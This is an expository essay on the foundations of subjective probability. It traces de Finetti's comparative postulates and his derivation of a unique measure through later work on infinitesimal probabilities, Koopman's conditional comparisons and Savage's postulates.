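Suppose the advantage is a bicycle and the sacrifices are hours of gardening. She would work ten hours to get the bicycle if Alba wins, and eight more to get it if either Alba or Berta wins. If she thinks Carla is at least as likely to win as Berta, she should also be willing to work the extra eight hours to add Carla instead of Berta. The chance of getting the bicycle if Alba or Carla wins is then worth at least 18 hours to her, as is the chance of getting it if Alba or Berta wins.

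### What the argument assumes

Step 3 is the weak point, because there De Finetti assumed that how a person ranks two additional events does not depend on which events she has already covered. When she judged C at least as probable as B, she was comparing receiving V if C occurs with receiving V if B occurs, and nothing else was at stake. In step 3 she will already receive V if A occurs, and the question is what she would sacrifice to add B or C. Adding B gives her V if A∪B occurs, and adding C gives her V if A∪C occurs. Ranking the two additions therefore means ranking A∪B against A∪C, which the argument was meant to settle. The assumption is very nearly the additivity postulate, expressed in terms of sacrifices.

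The assumption only concerns how the two additions rank by size, so it is weaker than it may look. After ten hours of gardening, the person may be too tired to work eight more hours for Berta and may offer only five. The argument still holds as long as she would offer at least five for Carla.

There is also a good reason to think the order should stay the same, although de Finetti did not spell it out. As with the betting tickets on pairs of runners, what is added matters only if A does not occur, and then the person faces the same choice as at the beginning. If she now reverses her preference, she must be letting it depend on the case where A occurs, in which both options give her the same thing.

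This defence relies on the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on cases where both give the same result. A person who rejects the additivity postulate can reject this principle too, and Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many sensible people do. De Finetti's argument therefore does not derive the postulate from a weaker assumption, but it does show what a person must believe to reject it.

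He also allowed V to be any advantage, and so took for granted that a person would rank events the same way for every advantage. But the homeowner who needs money most after a flood might rank "flood" above "no flood" if V is a sum of money and below it if V is a garden party.

De Finetti described his arguments as deliberately vague. He held that on such a question, the more precise a mathematical argument is, the less one should trust it, because precision takes it further from a psychological process that is vague by nature. This is a fair reply to someone who asks for an exact list of sacrifices or a unit for measuring them. It does not answer the objection to step 3 that the premise is too close to the conclusion, since stating the premise more exactly only makes this problem easier to see.

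In de Finetti's account, a person also suffers no penalty for violating the postulates. At the bank, incoherence means a sure loss, but here he redefines a coherent person as one whose comparisons satisfy the four postulates. *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2022) notes that justifications for axioms on comparisons have been discussed much less than those for numerical probabilities, and proposes an argument modelled partly on the Dutch book. Its central theorem is that a person's preferred acts make her systematically vulnerable to dominance exactly when no probability measure can represent her comparisons. One act dominates another if it turns out better whatever happens.

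Such a loss can occur in the race. Suppose a person would rather have a bicycle if Alba wins than if Berta wins, but would rather have one if "Berta or Carla" wins than if "Alba or Carla" wins. She holds a ticket on Berta and a ticket on "Alba or Carla", which together bring her one bicycle whoever wins. She pays a euro to exchange the ticket on Berta for one on Alba, and another euro to exchange the second ticket for one on "Berta or Carla". Her new tickets also bring her one bicycle whoever wins, so she has lost two euros.

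This gives her a practical reason to obey the additivity postulate, but it depends on the same kind of assumption as de Finetti's argument. She makes the two exchanges only if she judges each ticket without regard to the other. If she considered both together, she would see that the exchanges gain her nothing and would not pay for them.

### Two definitions and the Paris lectures

After stating the postulates, de Finetti returned to the betting bank, his device for measuring belief. He thought the comparative definition better captures what probability means to a person, although only the bank can measure the probability of a single event without comparing it to others.

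De Finetti took the comparison with temperature further. To get from "hotter" to degrees, one must also be able to compare differences in temperature and then fix two points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. A thermometer makes these steps unnecessary, but a person could read one without knowing that it measures heat. De Finetti argued that betting prices are different because the person who sets a price has to consider her own confidence in the event. He thought the agreement of the two definitions removed any remaining doubt about the bank.

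The agreement is incomplete because only the bank allows a possible event to be treated as no more probable than an impossible one. The agreement also depends on having enough events to compare, since many different prices fit the same ordering of the events in the race.

De Finetti (1937) summarized the comparative approach in a few sentences of *La prévision*, the text of his Paris lectures, and Suppes quotes them at length. An uncertain event can only seem more probable than another, less probable or equally probable. It always seems more probable than an impossible event and less probable than a necessary one, and "more probable" is transitive. To these "evidently trivial axioms" de Finetti added a fourth, that a comparison between two events is preserved when an event incompatible with both is joined to each. He mentioned the rule for adding two comparisons as a consequence. He presented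 the four axioms as enough to construct the whole theory of probability rigorously.

De Finetti returns to the ratio of favourable to possible cases in the same passage. When a person judges the cases equally probable, she can compare two events by comparing their ratios. De Finetti insisted that this does not make the result objective, because all the subjectivity is already in her judgment that the cases are equally probable. That judgment also requires that such cases exist, which none of the four postulates guarantees. Suppes therefore adds a fifth axiom stating that a suitable subdivision exists.

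## How the postulates produce one measure

De Finetti measured a person's confidence in an event by comparing the event with lotteries. A person who thinks all tickets in a 100-ticket lottery are equally likely to be drawn can ask whether she is more confident that Alba will win or that one of tickets 1 to 40 will be drawn. If she answers such questions for lotteries of every size, only one probability of Alba winning fits all her answers.

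De Finetti had already described this scale in the betting half of his 1931 essay, where drawing a white ball from an urn with m white balls among n represents the probability m/n. In the comparative half, he had to derive the scale from the four postulates alone. His proof, little more than a page long, covers the lotteries fully. For other events, it defines probabilities but does not show that they are additive.

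### Lotteries of every size

An equiprobable partition divides all possibilities into incompatible, equally probable events, called cells. In a lottery with N tickets, each cell is the event that one particular ticket comes up.

The race has three states, so none of its partitions has more than three cells. Adding a lottery with 100 tickets gives 300 states, each specifying the winner and the ticket drawn. The eight original events remain, but the person must now also rank events such as "Alba wins or ticket 7 comes up", and the larger ranking must satisfy the four postulates. When his proof requires a partition with N cells, De Finetti asks the reader to imagine one, without discussing this enlargement.

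Any two unions of equally many cells are equally probable. De Finetti mentions this only in passing, as a consequence of the additivity postulate, but it follows quickly from his rule (4′) for adding two comparisons. Tickets 1 and 2 together are as probable as tickets 2 and 5 together, because ticket 1 is as probable as ticket 2, and ticket 2 is as probable as ticket 5. The two sides stay equally probable as we add one more ticket to each, provided that neither side already contains the ticket added to it. We can therefore speak of "40 cells out of 100" without saying which 40.

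De Finetti proved in full that a union of more cells is strictly more probable than a union of fewer. Since only the number of cells matters, comparing tickets 1 to 40 with tickets 1 to 41 is enough. Suppose a person ranks the 40 tickets at least as high as the 41. Tickets 42 to 100 are incompatible with both events, so by the additivity postulate, adding them to both preserves the ranking. She then ranks "any ticket except 41" at least as high as the certain event. But ticket 41 may come up, so this contradicts the second postulate, which ranks every uncertain event strictly below the certain one.

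De Finetti also wrote out the last step concerning lotteries, which compares partitions of different sizes. It answers his question about the two urns, one with two white balls out of five and the other with three out of seven. He imagines a lottery with 5 × 7 = 35 tickets and sorts them into five equally probable groups of seven. Each group must also be as probable as a single ball in the first urn. If one group were more probable than one ball, every group would be more probable than every ball, since the groups are equally probable and so are the balls. Adding the five comparisons by (4′) would then make "one of the five groups" more probable than "one of the five balls", which is impossible because both are the certain event. The same argument shows that no group can be less probable than a ball.

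Drawing one of the two white balls from the first urn is therefore as probable as drawing one of 14 tickets out of 35. By the same reasoning, drawing one of the three white balls from the second urn is as probable as drawing one of 15 tickets out of 35, so the person must have more confidence in drawing white from the second urn. In general, m cells out of n are as probable as mn′ cells out of nn′, and m′ cells out of n′ are as probable as m′n cells out of nn′. De Finetti compares this to putting two fractions over a common denominator.

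### Placing an event on the scale

For an event E that is not a union of cells, such as Alba's victory, de Finetti defined the probability as the number x for which every union of cells with a ratio below x ranks below E, and every union with a ratio above x ranks above E. In the passage from his 1937 lectures that Suppes quotes, he calls this number "uniquely determined". Neither text proves that exactly one such number exists, but the proof is short.

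Suppose a lottery has N equally probable tickets, and let m be the largest number of tickets for which E is at least as probable as the event that one of them wins. Such an m exists because E is at least as probable as an impossible event, which is the case m = 0. Unless E is certain, it is strictly less probable than the event that one of m + 1 tickets wins. The probability of E therefore lies between m/N and (m + 1)/N.

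The intervals from different lotteries cannot conflict. Suppose E ranked between 23 and 24 cells of a 100-ticket lottery, but between 3 and 4 cells of a 10-ticket lottery. Then E would rank at least as high as 3 cells out of 10, which tie with 30 out of 100. But 30 cells out of 100 rank above 24, and 24 rank above E, so by transitivity E would rank above itself. The same reasoning shows that no lottery's lower limit m/N can exceed another lottery's upper limit. Hence the smallest number that no lower limit exceeds lies in all the intervals. It is the only number that does, because the interval for N tickets has width 1/N, which is smaller than the gap between any two given numbers when N is large enough.

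We can also use the lotteries to choose between the two measures that agreed with the same ordering of the race. If the person now ranks Alba's victory above winning with 43 tickets out of 100, she rules out the measure that gave Alba 0.40. Her ranking of the eight events did not imply this new judgment.

Nobody can compare events with infinitely many lotteries, so it matters how much can be measured with just one. According to Suppes, de Finetti did not formally take the step of measuring arbitrary events approximately. In Suppes's version, the person needs only n standard events of equal probability. Each event that ties with a union of them gets an exact probability, and any other event gets a lower and an upper probability that differ by 1/n. With 100 standard events, for example, an event that ranks between a union of 23 and a union of 24 has a lower probability of 0.23 and an upper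 probability of 0.24. Any other event between the same two unions gets the same limits, even if the person ranks one of the two events above the other.

### Why the numbers add

In the 1937 summary, de Finetti introduces the numerical measure and then states, without proof, the theorem that probabilities of incompatible events add. The proof requires only the scale and rule (4′).

Let E and F be incompatible events. Suppose that, with 100 tickets, E lies between 23 and 24 cells and F between 41 and 42. To find a lower limit for E∪F, take two sets of tickets that do not overlap:

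- E ranks at least as high as tickets 1 to 23.
- F ranks at least as high as tickets 24 to 64, which are 41 tickets.
- By (4′), E∪F ranks at least as high as tickets 1 to 64.

For the upper limit, tickets 1 to 24 together rank above E, and the 42 tickets from 25 to 66 together rank above F, so tickets 1 to 66 together rank above E∪F. It does not matter that Alba may win on the same day that ticket 7 comes up, because (4′) requires only that E be incompatible with F and that the two sets of tickets be incompatible with each other.

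P(E∪F) therefore lies between 0.64 and 0.66. P(E) is between 0.23 and 0.24 and P(F) is between 0.41 and 0.42, so P(E) + P(F) lies between the same limits, and the two numbers differ by at most 0.02. With 1,000 tickets, E might lie between 236 and 237 cells and F between 414 and 415. Both numbers would then lie between 0.650 and 0.652 and differ by at most 0.002.

In general, if E lies between m and m + 1 cells out of N, and F between k and k + 1, then

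(m + k)/N ≤ P(E∪F) ≤ (m + k + 2)/N.

P(E) + P(F) has the same limits, so

|P(E∪F) − [P(E) + P(F)]| ≤ 2/N for every N.

The left-hand side does not depend on N, and the right-hand side becomes as small as one likes, so the difference must be 0 and P(E∪F) = P(E) + P(F).

The proof assumes that the lottery has enough tickets. If m + k + 2 is greater than N, the upper limit exceeds 1 and holds trivially. The lower limit would fail if m + k were greater than N, but the postulates rule this out. For example, suppose E ranked at least as high as 60 tickets out of 100 and F at least as high as 50. Then E would rank strictly above tickets 1 to 50, and F at least as high as tickets 51 to 100. By (4′), E∪F would rank strictly above the certain event, which is impossible.

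P also assigns 1 to the certain event and is never negative, so it is a finitely additive probability. If A ≽ B, then every union of cells that ranks no higher than B also ranks no higher than A, so P(A) ≥ P(B). P is therefore an almost agreeing measure.

P is the only measure that almost agrees with the ordering. Any measure that does so must give tied events the same probability, so it gives each of the N cells 1/N and any m of them m/N. It must then give E a probability between m/N and (m + 1)/N whenever the person ranks E between m cells and m + 1 cells. Since this holds for every N, it gives E the same probability as P. Any other procedure for assigning probabilities that almost agree with the ordering would therefore produce the same measure as De Finetti's.

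### What each assumption contributes

The additivity postulate singles out one measure for the race only when the lotteries are included, because they supply enough events for comparison. If the postulate held only among the tickets, the lotteries would still fix a number for each event, but the numbers might not be additive.

Suppose a person knows so little about Alba that she has little confidence in either a win or a loss. She ranks "Alba wins" and "Alba does not win" each equal to 40 tickets out of 100. Each event gets exactly one number, 0.40, but the two numbers add up to 0.80 even though one of the events is certain to occur.

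Her opinion can be part of a complete ranking of all the events that combine Alba's result with the lottery. She might score each event by adding up points for the 100 tickets. A ticket adds 0.01 if drawing it makes the event certain, 0.004 if the event then depends on Alba's result, and nothing if the event is then impossible. The event that one of forty given tickets is drawn scores 40 × 0.01 = 0.40. "Alba wins" and "Alba does not win" each score 100 × 0.004 = 0.40. If the lottery has more tickets and the points per ticket shrink in proportion, both of these events still score 0.40.

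This ranking is complete and transitive because it is based on scores. It also places every uncertain event strictly between the impossible event and the certain one, so it satisfies de Finetti's first three postulates. Unions of tickets rank by how many tickets they contain, as the scale requires. But "Alba wins" ties with tickets 1 to 40, and "Alba does not win" ties with tickets 41 to 80. By (4′), the certain event would have to tie with all 80 tickets, which score only 0.80. The person therefore violates the additivity postulate, and her numbers are not a probability.

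The postulate thus ensures both that only the number of tickets matters and that the numbers read off the scale for other events form a probability. The existence of the lotteries is a separate, strong assumption. No finite algebra contains equiprobable partitions of every size, because a partition cannot have more cells than there are states.

De Finetti had some reason to think it harmless to assume that partitions into equally probable cases exist. He observed that in games, lotteries and draws, symmetry leads all or almost all people to judge the cases equally probable. But a person who suspects that a lottery is rigged cannot use it as a scale for measuring other probabilities, and has to find another. Savage later showed that partitions into nearly equally probable cases are enough to determine a single probability measure.

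Uniqueness also requires less than equiprobable partitions. Suppes obtains his standard events from the axiom that if A ≽ B, then there is an event C for which B∪C ties with A. On a finite set, this makes all possible outcomes equally probable, so exactly one measure agrees with the ordering. The two ties that gave Alba, Berta and Carla probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 also left exactly one agreeing measure, but that ordering violates Suppes's axiom. "Alba or Carla" ranks above "Berta or Carla", and no event C makes them tie, because the only way to enlarge "Berta or Carla" is to add Alba, which makes it certain.

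### Possible events with probability zero

Even with lotteries of every size, the measure may only almost agree with the ordering. De Finetti himself pointed out that a possible event can have probability zero. For example, a spinning pointer could stop exactly at 12 on a dial, so the second postulate ranks this event strictly above the impossible one. But the person may rank it below a single cell out of N, however large N is. Its probability then lies between 0 and 1/N for every N, so it is 0, the same as the impossible event's.

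De Finetti calls events that tie in the ordering "identically probable" and events with the same numerical probability "equally probable". He notes that identically probable events are always equally probable, but the converse does not always hold.

However, a sentence just before this has the implication backwards. In Torretti's translation, P(E) ≥ P(E′) implies E ≽ E′, but not conversely. In de Finetti's own example, the impossible event and the possible event both have probability 0, so the sentence would rank the impossible event at least as high as the possible one, which the second postulate forbids. In fact, E ≽ E′ implies P(E) ≥ P(E′), and the converse fails. Strict inequalities would also correct the sentence, since P(E) > P(E′) does imply E ≻ E′. No step of the derivation relies on this error.

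Regoli credits de Finetti with obtaining a measure that agrees with the ordering by requiring equiprobable partitions of every size, but de Finetti's own example shows that this requirement does not guarantee one. Wakker's ordering by length, with its tie-break for the left half of the line, shows that agreement can fail even without possible events of probability zero. Suppose each interval includes its left end but not its right, so that every possible event has positive length and positive probability. The line still has equiprobable partitions of every size. For two cells, each cell can combine a quarter of the line from the left half with a quarter from the right, and larger numbers of cells work in the same way. All four postulates hold, but the tie-break rules out an agreeing measure.

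The problem in both examples is a difference in probability too small for any lottery to detect. The measure agrees with the ordering exactly when there are no such differences, meaning that whenever A ≻ B, there is a lottery in which A ranks at least as high as m + 1 cells and B ranks no higher than m.

None of the postulates guarantees the Archimedean property that de Finetti had listed for addition laws, so he called the structure they allow "non-Archimedean". He considered the measurement satisfactory if one ignores infinitely small probabilities, those below 1/n for every positive whole number n.

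### Infinitely small probabilities since 1931

Later authors found ways to keep what de Finetti ignored. One way is to add to the number system a positive quantity ε that is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. If the events on the dial are finite combinations of arcs and single points, each point can have the value ε, and each arc that includes just one of its end points can have a value equal to its ordinary share of the circle.

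| Where the pointer stops | Ordinary probability | Value with ε |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere (impossible) | 0 | 0 |
| exactly at 12 | 0 | ε |
| exactly at 12 or exactly at 6 | 0 | 2ε |
| from 12 to 3, not including 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| from 12 to 3, including both | 1/4 | 1/4 + ε |
| anywhere except exactly at 12 | 1 | 1 − ε |

These values add like probabilities, and every possible event has a positive value. If the person ranks events by these values, her ranking satisfies all four postulates. The values preserve every strict comparison in that ranking, while the ordinary probabilities do not.

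Regoli reports a 1974 result by Louis Narens about measures with values in nonstandard models of the real numbers, which are enlarged number systems that contain infinitely small quantities. Such a measure can agree with an ordering exactly when, for each finite set of events, some ordinary measure agrees with the comparisons among them. De Finetti's four postulates do not ensure this. Any finite ordering that has an agreeing nonstandard measure also has an ordinary one, so the five-state orderings with no ordinary agreeing measure have no nonstandard one either.

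Regoli also describes a way to use ordinary numbers to compare events of probability zero, which she and Giulianella Coletti developed in 1983 from a suggestion by de Finetti. Event A ranks at least as high as event B if A is at least as probable as B given that at least one of them occurs. For example, given that the pointer has stopped exactly at 12, 3 or 6, "12 or 3" may have conditional probability 2/3 and "6" 1/3, although both events had probability 0 beforehand.

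This method does not capture the whole ordering on the dial. Given that the pointer stops on the arc from 12 to 3, including both ends, that arc and the same arc without 3 both have conditional probability 1, so they tie. But under the 1931 postulates the longer arc must rank higher, because the point at 3 ranks above the impossible event, and adding the rest of the arc to both must preserve that strict comparison. So once a possible event has probability zero, the conditional rule and the postulates cannot both hold in full. Regoli accordingly states the result for "a suitable set of axioms".

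*Standard and Nonstandard Representability of Positive Uncertainty Orderings* (Capotorti, Coletti and Vantaggi, 2014) gives axioms that characterize which positive orderings can be represented in ordinary numbers and which in an enlarged number system. The axioms also cover arbitrary collections of events, which need not form an algebra.

*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) contains the most general of these results. It starts from a person's ranking of gambles, which assign a numerical payoff to each state, on a utility scale fixed in advance. An event corresponds to the gamble that pays 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose the person is willing to exchange certain gambles for others, and that, for some positive multiples of these exchanges, the total she gives up pays at least as much in every state as the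 total she receives. She is incoherent if she strictly prefers one of the gambles she receives to the one she gives up for it, or if the total she gives up dominates the total she receives.

Pedersen and Alexander prove that a coherent ranking has a numerical representation if it is complete and transitive and covers a linear space of gambles that includes the constant ones. The values are formal power series in ε, such as 1/4 + 3ε − 2ε², and can have infinitely many terms. The first coefficient at which two series differ determines which is larger, so 1/4 + ε is larger than 1/4 but smaller than 1/4 + 2ε. In Wakker's example, the left half of the line can have the value 1/2 + ε/2 and the right half 1/2 − ε/2, which preserves the strict comparison between them.

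Their theorem allows different meanings of "dominates", and the choice determines whether a person can coherently rank a possible event equal to the impossible one. De Finetti's second postulate rules out this tie, but his betting bank lets a person price a possible event at 0. If one gamble dominates another when it never pays less and pays more in at least one state, the tie is incoherent, as under the postulate. If the dominating gamble must pay more by at least some fixed positive amount in every state, the tie is coherent, as with the bank.

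The extra numbers can also be necessary because there are too few real numbers. Pedersen and Alexander consider a set with more states than there are real numbers, and a person who thinks no two of them are equally likely. No real-valued measure can give each state its own probability, but a measure whose values are power series can.

Their result does not replace de Finetti's derivation, because coherence over gambles is a stronger premise than his four postulates on events. It also does not produce a unique measure. On the dial, one could give each point the value 2ε instead of ε, and change the other values to match, without changing any comparison. The lotteries determine only the ordinary part of each value, which is the probability that de Finetti defined.

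## Koopman and Savage, 1940 to 1954

De Finetti's derivation requires that a person can compare any two events and that equiprobable partitions of every size exist. In 1940 the American mathematician Bernard Koopman kept the partitions but allowed for events that a person cannot compare. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage kept complete comparisons and replaced the partitions with an assumption he found easier to accept. Because Savage started from choices between acts of every kind, his postulates yield utilities as well as probabilities.

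### Koopman's conditional comparisons

In *The Axioms and Algebra of Intuitive Probability*, Koopman (1940) compared conditional events. For example, a person may judge that Alba is at least as likely to win if it rains as Berta is if it stays dry. De Finetti's comparisons are the special case in which neither event has a condition. In his textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, Terrence Fine explains that Koopman's comparisons come from a person's own intuition. He quotes Koopman's remark that their basis is "as much of the aesthetic as of the logical order".

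Like de Finetti, Koopman required transitivity and ranked every possible event strictly above the impossible one. But he did not need to assume the additivity postulate, because it follows from three of his rules for conditional events. Suppose the race has heats and a final.

- If Alba is at least as likely as Berta to reach the final, and at least as likely to win it once there, she is at least as likely to win the race.
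- If Alba is at least as likely as Berta to win the race but no more likely to reach the final, she is at least as likely to win once there.
- If Alba is at least as likely as Berta to win, Berta is at least as likely as Alba to lose.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a single run that Alba, Berta or Carla wins, a person thinks Alba at least as likely to win as Berta. Neither can win unless Carla loses, so Carla's defeat corresponds to reaching the final. Given that Carla loses, Alba is at least as likely as Berta to win, so Berta is at least as likely as Alba to lose. "Berta and Carla both lose" is therefore at least as probable as "Alba and Carla both lose". Negating both events reverses the order, so "Alba or Carla wins" is at least as probable as "Berta or Carla wins", as the additivity postulate requires.

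Koopman dropped completeness, so his axioms allow a person to leave some pairs unranked. She may have no opinion, for example, on whether Alba is more likely to win in the rain than a lost letter is to turn up within a week. Without completeness, Koopman needed two further axioms that would follow from the others if every pair were comparable.

To obtain numerical probabilities, Koopman assumed that for every n there are n incompatible events that the person considers equally probable given that one of them occurs. Unlike the cells of de Finetti's partitions, these events need not cover all possibilities. A person can compare the event that Alba wins, given what the person knows about the race, with the event that a ticket numbered 1 to 40 is drawn, given that one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

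If she can rank Alba's victory against any number of tickets in any lottery, the victory has a single probability, as in de Finetti's derivation. But she may rank it above 30 tickets out of 100 and below 50, and have no opinion about the numbers in between. Its probability then has a lower limit of 0.30 and an upper limit of 0.50, and larger lotteries need not narrow this range. Regoli therefore mentions Koopman among those who worked on imprecise numerical probabilities.

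Koopman also did not use de Finetti's argument based on what a person would give up for a prize. Savage, who emphasized decisions in his own work, noted that Koopman gave them little emphasis.

### Savage's acts and postulates

Savage presented his theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), which first appeared in 1954. He wrote that he had derived the book's view of probability mainly from de Finetti's work. But he wanted criteria for choosing between courses of action, and he had no interest in judgments of probability that could never affect what a person does.

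An act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. In Savage's example, a man making an omelet has five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives him a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash in either case. A bet is an act with only two consequences.

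In the postulates, f ≽ g means that the person likes act f at least as much as act g. The act xEf gives the consequence x if E occurs and otherwise gives whatever f gives. A bet on A with prize x and worse result y is therefore xAy. The letter x can also stand for the act that gives x in every state. An event is null if the person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event. To compare f and g given E, the person changes them so that they agree outside E and then compares the results.

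*Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) gives a compact version of Savage's first six postulates, and *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) lists all seven.

- P1. The person can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive: f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
- P2, the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence on E, replacing it in both with another consequence does not change the preference: xEf ≽ xEg if and only if yEf ≽ yEg.
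- P3. The ranking of two consequences does not depend on the event on which she receives them: if E is not null, xEf ≽ yEf if and only if x ≽ y.
- P4. The event she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize: if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.
- P5. She is not indifferent to everything: x ≻ y for some x and y.
- P6. If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x she can divide the states into finitely many parts E₁, …, Eₙ so fine that changing one of the acts to x on any one part does not affect the preference: xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg for every i.
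- P7. If, given E, she likes f at least as much as each consequence that g has in E, she likes f at least as much as g given E. The same holds with both preferences reversed.

Savage used the postulates mainly to check his own decisions. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and on reflection he could always give up one of the three preferences. He considered allowing pairs of acts that a person cannot compare, but guessed that this would be unproductive.

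Savage introduced P2 with a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, object that this story concerns only two acts, whereas P2 relates two pairs of acts. The story is connected to P2 because a preference "if the Republican wins" must make sense on its own. It does so only if it does not depend on what either act would bring if the Democrat won, which is what P2 requires.

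P3 seems to have obvious counterexamples. Before a picnic, a person may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, then change her mind on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit is not a consequence in his sense. Consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while they swim. This answers the counterexample, but it makes some acts hard to imagine, because a person must now be able to consider a bet that gives her a refreshing swim if the picnic takes place far from water.

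### Ranking events by bets

Savage defined the ranking of events by preferences between bets with the same prize and the same worse result:

A ≽ B if and only if xAy ≽ xBy, where x ≻ y.

P5 provides a suitable x and y, and P1 makes the ranking complete and transitive.

Savage described how an observer might use this definition. Someone takes a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox, and the observer wants to know which she thinks is more likely to be good. He offers her a dollar if the egg she picks turns out to be good. He also promises to exchange both eggs for two that are certainly good, whichever she picks, so that only the dollar depends on her guess.

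Such a test rules out further questions. If a hot man is offered a swim, a shower or a beer and takes the swim, he can no longer show by a choice which of the other two he would have preferred. Savage's colleague W. Allen Wallis suggested asking him to rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him the one he ranked higher, so that he has a reason to rank them honestly.

The definition would be ambiguous without P4. Suppose a person thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow. An umbrella is worth 3 to her if it rains and 1 if it is dry, while a bicycle is worth 4 if it rains and 5 if it is dry. In either weather she prefers the bicycle to the umbrella and the umbrella to nothing, so she satisfies P3. But she would rather bet on rain if the prize is the umbrella, and on dry weather if the prize is the bicycle. An observer would conclude from the first choice that she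 thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, and from the second that she thinks it is less likely. P4 excludes such a person, but it does not exclude someone who values every prize twice as much in the rain. Later authors took up this problem.

Savage defended P4 by saying it would be unreasonable to change one's guess about the eggs because the prize fell from a dollar to a penny. He admitted that a person might think less carefully for a penny, so he pretended that thinking takes no effort.

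### Additivity from the sure-thing principle

De Finetti's additivity postulate follows from P2. Let C be incompatible with both A and B, and compare bets on A∪C and B∪C that have the same prize x and the same worse result y.

| Act | A but not B | B but not A | both A and B | C | none of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet on A∪C | x | y | x | x | y |
| bet on B∪C | y | x | x | x | y |
| bet on A | x | y | x | y | y |
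| bet on B | y | x | x | y | y |

The bets on A∪C and B∪C both give x if C occurs. Replacing this common x with y turns them into the bets on A and B and leaves the other columns unchanged. By P2, the replacement does not affect the preference, so

x(A∪C)y ≽ x(B∪C)y if and only if xAy ≽ xBy.

This means that A∪C ≽ B∪C if and only if A ≽ B, by the definition of the ranking of events. Savage described the result in terms of a consolation prize. A person guessing which of two events will occur makes the same guess even if she will also win when some third event occurs instead.

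This derivation repairs the weak point in de Finetti's argument from sacrifices, because Savage explicitly stated the principle that de Finetti had taken for granted, and applied it to all acts. Anyone who rejects the additivity postulate, as Ellsberg later did, must therefore also reject P2.

A person can, however, satisfy the additivity postulate and still violate P2. Suppose she gives each of the three runners the same chance of winning, and rates an act by the expected value of the smaller payoff from two imagined, independent runs of the race. For any fixed prize, she prefers a bet that covers more runners, so she ranks events by how many runners they contain, and this ranking satisfies the additivity postulate. But her preferences among the following acts, with payoffs in euros, violate P2.

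| Act | Alba wins | Berta wins | Carla wins | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/9 |
| g | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12/9 |
| f′ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40/9 |
| g′ | 3 | 3 | 10 | 34/9 |

She prefers g to f, but reverses her preference when both acts pay 10 euros instead of nothing if Carla wins. The additivity postulate concerns only bets with two consequences, so it does not rule out this pattern, which involves three. Expected utility requires P2 in full.

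### Savage's conditions on events and de Finetti's

Savage obtains three conditions on the ranking of events from P1 to P5, and P6 adds a richness condition.

| Subject | De Finetti, 1931 | Savage, 1954 | Savage's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | complete and transitive | the same | P1 |
| the impossible event | strictly below every possible event | not above any event, and strictly below the certain event | P3 and P5 |
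| additivity | A ≽ B if and only if A∪C ≽ B∪C | the same | P2 |
| richness | equiprobable partitions of every size | sufficiently fine partitions | P6 |

The main difference is in how events rank against the impossible event. Receiving the prize on one more event cannot make a bet worse, so no event ranks below the impossible one. It makes the bet strictly better only if the added event is not null. A person can therefore know that an event is logically possible and still rank it equal to the impossible event. De Finetti's second postulate forbids this, although his betting bank allows it.

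### Fine partitions instead of equal ones

Savage knew that he could obtain numerical probabilities by assuming equiprobable partitions of every size, as de Finetti had. A person would have such partitions if she firmly believed that some coin was fair, because she would then consider all sequences of a given number of tosses equally probable. But he thought readers might reasonably call the assumption ad hoc. He also considered such a coin an idealization, and P6 does not require one.

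Applied to bets, P6 means that if A ≻ B, a person can divide the states into finitely many parts E₁, …, Eₙ so fine that adding any one of them to B still leaves A ahead:

A ≻ B∪Eᵢ for every i.

Suppose she thinks Alba more likely to win than Berta. Savage would let her choose a coin and toss it many times. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Even if the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence, ten heads, has a probability of about 0.6 per cent. She will probably still prefer a bet on Alba to a bet that pays if Berta wins or the coin lands heads ten times in a row. If she doesn't, she can toss the coin more times. She need not consider the coin fair or know how biased it is.

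Savage measures probabilities against nearly uniform partitions, in which no r parts together are more probable than any r + 1 parts. For example, three parts with probabilities 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 form such a partition, because the most probable part is less probable than any two parts together.

To construct these partitions, he first shows how to divide the states into two halves. He forms two groups of states and a remainder, such that adding the remainder to either group makes that group at least as probable as the other. He then keeps moving states from the remainder into the groups, so that the remainder eventually becomes less probable than any given non-null event. In the limit he has two halves so close in probability that, if one were less probable, adding any non-null event to it would make it at least as probable as the other.

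P6 then implies that the two halves are equally probable. If one were more probable, there would be a partition in which no part, added to the less probable half, would make it as probable as the other. But at least one part must include a non-null piece of the more probable half, and adding that part would make the less probable half as probable as the other, a contradiction. Repeating the division gives four equally probable parts, then eight, and so on.

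This construction uses unions of infinitely many events, which Savage could form because he counted every set of states as an event. Wakker later proved that an agreeing measure also exists when the events form only an algebra.

Measurement then proceeds much as in de Finetti's argument. Given a nearly uniform partition with n parts, let k be the largest number for which some k parts are together no more probable than B. Any measure that almost agrees with the ordering must satisfy

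(k − 1)/n ≤ P(B) ≤ (k + 2)/n.

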